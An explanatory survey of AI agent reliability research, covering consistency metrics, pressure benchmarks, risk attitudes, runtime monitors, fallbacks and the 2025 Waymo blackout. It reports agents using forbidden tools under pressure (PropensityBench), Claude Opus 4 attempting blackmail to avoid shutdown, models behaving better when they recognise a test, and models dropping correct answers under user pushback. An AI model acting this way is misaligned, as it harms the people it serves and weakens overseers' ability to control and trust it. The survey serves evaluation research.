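Researchers often report how many tasks an agent solves at least once in *k* runs. If the runs are independent and the agent solves a task with probability *p* in each, the probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which rises with *k*. The probability that it succeeds in all *k* runs is *p*^*k*, which falls as *k* rises.

Two agents with 90% accuracy can differ in how consistently they solve each task. One might have a 90% chance of solving every task, while the other always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest.

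| Runs | First agent, at least one success | First agent, all successes | Second agent, either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 66% | 90% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 43% | 90% |

A programmer who can check each attempt with automated tests would prefer the first agent, because a second or third try will nearly always work. An airline would usually prefer the second, because each refund request gets only one attempt, and staff can take over the kinds of request the agent can't handle once they know which those are.

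Real agents fall between these extremes. Shunyu Yao and colleagues, who introduced the all-of-*k* measure for agents in 2024, tested GPT-4o on simulated requests to a shop. It completed about 61% of the requests in a single run, but fewer than 25% in all eight runs. If its chance of success had been 61% on every request, it would have completed only about 2% in all eight, so it must have handled some requests far more reliably than others.

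A few runs give little evidence of how reliably an agent performs any one task. An agent that succeeds in five out of five runs could still have a failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence, and eight successes out of eight only lower that limit to 31%. Averages over many tasks are more precise, which is why studies of consistency report them.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and May 2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

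The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates customer service. They used its airline tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they kept only the other 26.

The agents attempted each task five times under identical conditions. To measure the effect of wording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction that kept its meaning but imitated real users' typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In another test, they made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, for example through timeouts and server errors. They also changed data formats, such as field names and the way dates were written. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to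 100, and a language model checked the record of the run for broken rules.

The study measures outcome consistency as

outcome consistency = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p* − 1)²

where the sum runs over the *T* tasks and *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solved a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or never does, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that fails everything therefore gets a perfect score, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Five runs also make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. One that succeeded half the time on every task should score 0, but would score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly.

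Robustness is a ratio:

robustness = min(accuracy under changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, 1)

Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's overall reliability as the average of its consistency, robustness and predictability. An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 60% after they are reworded has a robustness to rewording of 0.75 (60% divided by 80%). Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's confidence. They leave rule violations out of the average because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

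The researchers acknowledge that none of these scores measures reliability as engineers define it, which is as a probability. They argue that the classical definition needs an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, and that general-purpose agents don't yet have any of these. The scores are suitable for comparing agents, but an airline couldn't use them to predict how many wrong refunds it would pay.

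### What improved and what lagged

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where agents work on the open web and can go wrong in many more ways.

Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Newer models also broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks. Serious violations were rare, and the most common type was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

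Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to use the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. On GAIA, the amount of computation also varied widely between runs of the same task, which makes costs hard to predict.

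Agents also remained poor at telling their successes from their failures. On GAIA, this ability hardly improved, and it fell in some of the newest models. It improved on τ-bench, but it started so low that for most models, discarding the least confident answers worked no better than discarding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An airline that sent only low-confidence cases to its staff would therefore have caught few of the errors.

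### Why rewording can hurt more than broken tools

Most models scored close to the maximum for robustness to tool faults and changed data formats. Their robustness to rewording varied much more, with large drops for several models on GAIA. One explanation is that an agent can easily recognise a server error and try again, but gets no warning when it misreads a question. On GAIA, it may then search for the wrong thing and build on what it finds. τ-bench allows fewer actions, so an agent that reads a request slightly differently will usually still take the same action, and most of the newest models lost little accuracy there.

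The fault test was also milder than it sounds. According to the study's pseudocode, the test software retries each failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees an error in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would see no errors in about four tasks out of five. Rewording, by contrast, affects every task in that part of the test. The study is therefore good evidence that wording matters, but weak evidence that agents cope well with a serious tool failure.

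Rabanser and colleagues list further limits. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and they tested each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Using a language model to judge rule violations also introduces errors. They switched off random word choice where possible, so agents running with ordinary settings may be less consistent than the scores indicate. With only 26 airline tasks, the result of a single task changes accuracy by almost 4 percentage points.

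### Whether better models will make these measures redundant

Some people argue that developers should work on capability because reliability will follow. An agent that solved every task would also be perfectly consistent, and could accurately report 100% confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder tasks. Until they are nearly perfect, two agents can have the same accuracy while one fails on a known set of tasks and the other fails unpredictably.

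Under the consistency formula, an agent with 70% accuracy can have a true consistency anywhere from 0.16 to 1, so accuracy is a poor guide to consistency at that level. The range narrows to 0.64 to 1 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 to 1 at 99%. Separate measurements of consistency will therefore matter less on any task that agents come to solve almost every time. The same isn't true of robustness or side effects. An agent could solve 99% of test tasks and still fail on reworded ones, or delete a database in the remaining 1%.

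### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that gives the probability of success at each length. It then reports the lengths at which that probability is 50% and 80%.

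| Model | METR's estimate | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

The task length at 50% success grew almost fivefold between these two models, but the length at 80% success less than doubled. In February 2026, METR estimated the 50% length for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, but warned that the estimate was extremely noisy because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. Newer models can do more, so these figures are better evidence about the gap between the two thresholds than about what agents can do today.

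The gap would be smaller if errors built up at a steady rate. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in 2025 that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would then be 32% of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. That gives 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not far from the measured 15. For Claude Opus 4.5 it gives about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27. Opus 4.5 completed some very long tasks and failed some short ones, so something other than length must have made those short tasks hard. Splitting a long job into short pieces therefore wouldn't necessarily make such an agent dependable.

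Even 80% is far below what most unsupervised work requires. METR's curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at 50% success and *b* is the steepness. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a *b* of about 0.58. The curve then reaches 90% at about 7 minutes and 99% at about 7 seconds. The last number is absurd as a prediction, because the curve mostly reflects much longer tasks. Anyone who needs 99% success on five-minute tasks has to test many five-minute tasks. The thresholds are also averages over tasks, so they don't show whether an agent at 50% solves every task half the time or half the tasks every time.

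### Deadlines, threats and forbidden tools

The tests so far involve ordinary tasks, but an agent in use may also face a deadline or a demanding manager. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such pressure makes agents break rules. It runs 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the spread of AI systems beyond human control, each with six kinds of pressure.

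In each scenario, the agent has a job to do and two simulated tools that could complete it. Its instructions forbid one of the tools and explain the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error isn't its fault. If it doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure from increasingly senior people. A deadline might shrink from more than six months to less than an hour, or the company might come closer to bankruptcy. In other messages, the senders offer the agent more authority, cut its resources or threaten to replace it. The agent can give up at any time, which is the right choice. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point.

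| Model | Before any pressure | After up to 12 messages | After up to 12 messages, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

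Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 looked equally safe before the pressure began but ended more than 65 percentage points apart, a difference that a test without pressure would not have shown.

The last column shows how much the tool's name mattered. In one scenario, the researchers renamed a tool for forcing "privilege escalation" as one for "direct log access". The tool did the same thing, and the instructions still forbade it and described the consequences. Yet with such renaming, o4-mini's rate almost quadrupled across the scenarios. When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so questioning an agent about its rules is a poor substitute for watching it work.

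The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% probably overstates the effect of pressure, because each message also gives the agent another chance to use the forbidden tool. GPT-4o used it 4.7% of the time in the first round. If each of the 13 rounds had carried the same risk independently, the chance of using it at least once would have been 1 − 0.953^13, or about 47%, which is close to GPT-4o's actual score. The same calculation gives only 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain its 77.8%. Sending 12 neutral reminders instead of threats would help to separate the effect of pressure from that of repetition.

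The percentages don't show how often current agents break rules at work, because all 12 models are now old and few real tasks have a permitted method that never works. The test is still useful for comparing models, and a developer could repeat it with a company's own tools and rules.

### Hostile conversations

Pressure can also come from a user who keeps disputing a correct answer. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied how long nine models kept giving the correct answer under this pressure. It used 700 questions from 39 academic subjects and included only conversations in which the first answer was right. The user then challenged that answer in up to eight follow-up messages, for example by claiming expertise, appealing to emotion, being rude or saying that everyone else disagreed.

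They analysed the results with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. If *h*(*t*) is the probability that a model gives its first wrong answer in round *t*, having been right until then, the probability of lasting beyond round *t* is

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

Of the 140 conversations set aside for testing, 88 included a wrong answer within eight rounds, and the first one came in round 5.7 on average. If the risk had been the same in every round, that average would have been about 3.9, so the risk rose as the conversations went on. A test with one or two challenges would have missed most of these failures.

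Sudden changes of subject or wording between messages sharply increased the risk. Gradual change over the whole conversation appeared to lower it, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models adapt. Another explanation is that change accumulates as a conversation goes on, so conversations that lasted longer would show more of it even if it did not lower the risk.

The study treats all wrong answers alike, stops after eight rounds and covers models that newer ones have since replaced. It also tests answers to questions, not actions. An equivalent test for an agent would have a customer ask eight times for a refund that the rules forbid. Testers could then use the same formula to analyse the round in which the agent gives in.

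### Attitudes to risk

Two agents that agree on how dangerous a situation is may still act differently. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), Sun, Min and colleagues at the University of Florida and Northeastern University tried to measure this difference separately from the ability to judge danger. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a simulated drone in wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. Each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted the participants' decisions into five categories from most cautious to most aggressive. They then fitted a curve to each participant's ratings and decisions to show how boldly that participant acts at a given level of perceived danger.

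Most models were consistent within a task. At similar danger ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same category of decision 99.7% of the time, compared with 80.3% for Grok 4. Five of the six models also kept the same order from most cautious to most aggressive across all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive in the drone task but the most cautious in the other two. As a group, the models covered a much narrower range than the people did.

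The evidence for a general attitude to risk is weaker than it first appears, because the five models' rankings agree perfectly only after the researchers leave out Grok 4. With all six models, the ranking in the drone task had no statistically significant relation to the rankings in the other two tasks. The models also rated the drone's danger after the flight, so a crash could have affected the rating. A hospital that wants a cautious model should therefore test it on hospital decisions and not rely on its record with investments.

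Training and reputation both make it harder to choose a model. Ouyang and Yun studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more averse to risk. Users may not be able to guess a model's attitude to risk after such training. *Understanding How AI Performs in High-Risk Situations* (gHale, 2026), an article on an industrial security website, reports that the Florida team also asked specialists to rank unnamed models from records of their decisions, and that the rankings differed markedly from the models' measured attitudes.

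More recent models have become steadier in simple gambles. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a certain number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20. An agent that cares only about the average would switch to the certain payment at about 10. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, which means it gave up some expected winnings for certainty, and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers treat as neutral given how they estimate the switching point. Rewording the offer or adding irrelevant facts made almost no difference to GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was the exception. Its switching point moved by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the offers together or separately. (One passage of the paper calls it the most stable of the four, but the measurements show the opposite.)

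These results partly support the view that reliability follows capability. Newer models appear steadier because they calculate the expected value and act on it. But evaluating a gamble with stated odds takes one step and a simple formula. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about such gambles may not predict what it does as an agent, where nobody states the odds. None of these experiments added deadlines or threats, so they don't show whether a cautious model stays cautious under pressure.

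### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that can tell a test from real use might behave better in the test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether records of conversations and agent tasks came from evaluations or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, well above the 0.5 of random guessing but below the 0.92 of the human comparison group. Tests set in simulated companies with invented names and convenient opportunities to misbehave are probably easy to recognize.

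Models can behave very differently when they conclude that they are being tested. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, put models in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs when its assigned goal also conflicted with the company's new direction. In a separate version, the researchers told the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was a test.

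This comparison doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, because the same features of a run could have influenced both. Later that year, Anthropic tested for causation more directly in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing patterns inside the model that its researchers had linked to recognising evaluations. Some kinds of harmful behaviour became more common.

The bias could also go the other way. An agent that recognises PropensityBench's scenarios as artificial might use a forbidden tool because nothing real is at stake. The benchmark's "evaluation awareness" pressure consists of telling the agent that nobody is checking its actions closely, so it doesn't measure whether the agent recognises a test.

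Repeating a test doesn't solve the problem of agents recognising it, because an agent that recognises it once will probably recognise it every time. Testers can make a test harder to recognise by building tasks from records of real work, with real file names, ordinary mistakes and no obvious temptation. They can also compare how the agent behaves in tests and on similar tasks in real use. If it breaks a rule in 1 of 1,000 test tasks but in 10 of 1,000 similar real ones, the test understates how often the agent breaks the rule, whether or not the agent recognised the test.

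## Monitoring in operation and handing over to a fallback

Tests and proofs miss some failures, so engineers also try to limit the harm when one occurs. They can add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the system during operation and raises an alarm when the system's output is too unreliable to use. A fallback then takes over, such as a simpler controller, a safe stop or a person. This way, an obstacle detector can fail in fog without causing a collision, as long as the monitor detects the failure, the handover happens in time and the fallback can handle the situation.

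### Answering only when confident

The simplest monitor uses the model's own confidence. In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes every other case to the fallback. In an invented example, the obstacle detector gets 354 of 10,000 test pictures wrong, and the table shows the results for different thresholds.

| Confidence threshold | Share answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
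|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 354 | 3.5% |
| 80% | 95% | 179 | 1.9% |
| 95% | 85% | 59 | 0.7% |
| 99% | 70% | 14 | 0.2% |

As the threshold rises, more pictures must go to the fallback for each error avoided. The 80% threshold passes 500 pictures to the fallback and avoids 175 errors, or about one error for every three pictures. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% passes on another 1,500 pictures and avoids only 45 more errors, or about one for every 33.

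In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best confidence threshold for answering a case rather than passing it on. If passing on a case is a twentieth as bad as making an error, the system should answer whenever the probability of an error is below 1 in 20, so the threshold is 95%. The rule assumes that the model's confidence is well calibrated.

Developers can also choose a threshold that guarantees a maximum error rate. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv did this in 2017 for a network that classified ImageNet photographs, counting an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's top five. They guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, an error rate of at most 2% on the pictures the network answered, which were almost 60% of the total. The guarantee holds only for pictures from the same source as those they used to set the threshold.

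A higher threshold can even lower accuracy in some conditions. Erik Jones and colleagues showed in 2021 that selective prediction can raise average accuracy while lowering it for particular groups. This could happen to the obstacle detector if dense fog made it 99% confident that the road was clear. Raising the threshold would then discard its less confident answers in thin fog, many of them correct, and keep its confident errors in dense fog. Confidence was also unhelpful for the satellite networks under heavy cloud and for most of the customer service agents.

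### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can instead examine the input and raise an alarm if it looks unlike the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. One common method stores the network's internal representations of its training images and measures the distance from a new image's representation to the nearest stored one. Developers then set the alarm threshold so that, for example, only 2% of ordinary images exceed it.

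Another method is to train a generative model to estimate how probable each picture is, and to treat improbable pictures as unfamiliar. This can fail badly. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles and found that the models assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the animals and vehicles.

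A network can also get an unfamiliar input right or a familiar one wrong. For example, the detector may correctly identify a purple crate although its training data contained only brown ones, and miss a brown crate in ordinary evening light. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs test for the wrong thing, because they treat a classifier's uncertainty, or an unusual internal representation, as if it meant that the input came from a different distribution than the training data.

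Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that in some situations no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably, and identified conditions under which one can. The clearest obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the same picture could come from a hazy day in the training data or from thin fog outside it, a monitor has to treat both cases alike and will be wrong about one of them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) presents algorithms that can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if they lie at least a fixed distance from all familiar ones. A monitor is therefore more likely to detect a completely white picture than one with light mist.

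Experiments also show that a monitor's score in one test does not reliably predict its score in another, so manufacturers have to test a monitor in the conditions it is meant for, such as fog. *TASTE* (2026) compared detection methods on several kinds of shift, including small images with 19 types of corruption, such as fog and snow, at five strengths. Performance varied substantially with the dataset, the corruption and the kind of shift. Fahim Tajwar and colleagues found the same inconsistency in 2021, and newer methods have not removed it.

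Distribution shift can also make failures harder to notice. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested vision models on scenes containing patches designed to mislead them. On familiar kinds of scene, a small vision-language model called InternVL3-2B failed in 57.7% of cases, nearly always by not reporting the object. On driving scenes from a Waymo dataset, it failed in only 35.4% of cases, and these omissions fell from 56.7% to 4.6% of cases, but other failures rose from 1% to about 31%. In most of these, the model reported the object in the wrong place or reported something else, and later components can't distinguish such an answer from a correct one. Conventional object detectors changed much less and still failed mainly by omission.

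### Why most alarms can be false

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if the monitor seems accurate. Suppose 1% of inputs are unusual, and the monitor flags 95% of those and 2% of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 unusual ones and 198 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so only 95 of its 293 alarms, or 32%, are correct.

On the mountain road, where 20% of encounters are foggy, 92% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. For 90% of its alarms to be correct on the original road, its false alarms would have to fall from 2% of ordinary encounters to about 0.1%.

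Checking every picture separately makes a false alarm more likely during an encounter. If each of the 60 pictures in a clear encounter independently had a 2% chance of triggering a false alarm, 70% of clear encounters would contain at least one (1 − 0.98^60). Engineers therefore often require several alarms in a row before handing over to the fallback, which delays the response.

The monitor's benefit depends on which failures it catches. In a million encounters, the obstacle detector misses about 50 obstacles in fog and 50 in clear weather. If the monitor catches 95% of foggy encounters and the fallback never fails, the total could drop from about 100 misses to about 51. That would take 29,300 handovers, or roughly 600 for each collision avoided. But the monitor would still overlook 500 foggy encounters. If these included all 50 in which the detector misses the obstacle, perhaps because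 the same haze caused both to fail, the monitor would prevent no misses in fog. Testers therefore have to measure how often the detector and the monitor fail in the same encounters.

### Runtime assurance

For a system that controls movement, engineers can prove that the handover will happen in time. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the basic design in the 1990s under the name Simplex, and aviation engineers now usually call it runtime assurance. In an aircraft, it could work like this:

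1. An AI controller proposes a command. Nobody has to verify the AI.
2. A monitor reads the aircraft's height and speed from trusted sensors. It calculates whether a simple, verified controller could still recover if the AI flew the aircraft until the next check.
3. If recovery would still be possible, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, a switch disconnects the AI and the simple controller pulls the aircraft up.
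5. The AI regains control only when the aircraft is well clear of danger, so that the two controllers don't keep alternating.

Suppose the aircraft is descending at 20 metres per second towards flat ground, and the simple controller can accelerate it upwards at 10 metres per second squared. Stopping the descent takes 20²/(2 × 10) = 20 metres of height. But half a second may pass between the last check and the start of the recovery. If the AI accelerates the descent as much as the aircraft allows in that time, say at 5 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses 10.6 metres and reaches 22.5 metres per second. Recovery then needs another 25.3 metres. If the altimeter can be wrong by 10 metres, the switch has to act when the altimeter reads about 46 metres.

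For this design, engineers have to prove that the simple controller can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely from every state in which the monitor lets the AI continue. They also have to prove that no AI command can take the aircraft out of those states before the switch can act. They can use reachability analysis for both proofs. In addition, they have to show that the monitor and switch run on time even if the AI software crashes or overloads its computer. The proofs cover any AI behaviour, so developers can retrain the network without repeating them.

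The US Air Force has used a similar design on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot in place of the AI. An automatic ground collision avoidance system compares a predicted recovery path with a map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. This has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. The system's designers ranked avoiding harm and not hindering the pilot above preventing collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with normal flying.

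In 2020, Darren Cofer and colleagues applied runtime assurance to a neural network that used a camera to guide a taxiing aircraft. Monitors could intervene before the aircraft ran off the runway. Stopping is a good fallback during taxiing, but an aircraft can't stop in flight.

The design is harder to apply to perception. An altimeter measures height independently of the AI, but a monitor that uses the obstacle detector's own camera has to solve the same problem as the detector to determine whether a crate is ahead. The monitor needs another source of information, such as radar. Engineers also have to show that the fallback is safe in the conditions that trigger it, and a stop that is harmless for one car can block a street when many cars stop at once.

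### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive. Many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. During the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the outage also caused a spike in requests, and the backlog left some cars stopped in already crowded streets.

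At a California Public Utilities Commission conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the commission figures and a timeline. At first, its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

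Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion. Some cars stopped more than once, so the "more than 1,500" stalled robotaxis in a summary by the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, is actually the number of stops.

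City records describe a more serious disruption. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. In seven incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

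The two accounts differ on when the trouble started. More than two hours before the surge that Waymo describes, firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic to make room for other crews. Most reports to the city came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The streets didn't clear at once partly because Waymo let passengers finish their trips, as its incident manager told city supervisors in March, according to The Voice of San Francisco. SFMTA accepts that it cannot use its records to fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

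The cars crossed thousands of dark traffic signals, so a test that scored each signal separately would have made them look good. The failure was in their fallback, which was to wait in a traffic lane. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith questions whether this should count as a fallback at all. Under the industry's usual classification, a Level 4 car must reach a safe state without human help, while a Level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car that pauses in an active lane when a human driver would not arguably belongs in Level 3.

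### When every car asks for help at once

A shared fallback can run out quickly, even if its staffing looks generous. Suppose a company has 20 remote workers helping 800 cars. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once an hour and each request takes a worker 30 seconds, so about seven workers are busy at a time. If the cars ask independently, more than 20 workers would be needed less than 0.001% of the time.

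In a blackout, each car meets a dark signal it is unsure about after every 10 minutes of driving. The 800 cars would then make up to 80 requests a minute, but the workers can answer only 40. The queue grows until 400 cars are stopped, each for 10 minutes, and the 400 still driving make only 40 new requests a minute. Half the fleet is then blocking streets, although the cars drive as well as before and the workers answer as fast.

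The company could prevent the backlog by roughly doubling its staff within minutes. It could also have the cars ask for help only a third as often, which would keep about 13 workers busy. The order in which workers answer requests also matters. Smith noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so a worker who answers requests in order of arrival may release a car that is still blocked. Smith also warns that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays escalate beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

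Outsiders can't repeat this calculation with Waymo's real numbers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says that answers take seconds on average and that the cars resolve most requests themselves before an answer arrives, but it treats the frequency of requests as confidential. The office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* found that all seven companies the senator asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

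### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's changes

Fortune reported that Philip Koopman saw the blackout as an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. He was more concerned that thousands of robotaxis could block the roads after an earthquake. He wanted Waymo to hold mock disaster drills with city officials, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he said regulators should require some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

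There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that its staff can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, and a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars there no longer need to ask for help at dark signals. The company told supervisors that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that it gave no figure for the additional staff. From July 2026, a state law required companies to connect first responders to a person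 within 30 seconds.

Reducing requests is a sensible remedy, since the backlog came from demand that rose everywhere at once. But it removes a human check in the conditions for which Waymo had introduced it, so the company needs evidence that its cars cross dark signals safely without one. It also solves only the problem of dark signals. An earthquake could cause a surge of requests about rubble, damaged roads and police officers directing traffic, and could also cut the phone network. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that cars also ran out of charge and blocked San Francisco traffic around the Fourth of July holiday. An outage can also leave police directing traffic by hand, which *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) describes as the problem behind one of Waymo's November recalls.

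### People as the fallback

A person who answers promptly can still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, says that the car sent a query to a remote worker about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Waymo says its cars can reject unsafe advice, but this car did not reject the worker's answer. Nobody was hurt.

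More often, the machine makes the mistake and the person fails to catch it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had none. Both groups could see the same instruments, but when the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid.

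Expertise only partly helps people catch an AI's mistakes. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. A hospital that relies on a doctor to correct the AI should therefore measure how the two perform together when the AI is wrong.

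When an AI makes fewer errors, the people checking it can miss a larger share of them, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People may also learn to ignore alarms if two in three are false, as with the fog monitor.

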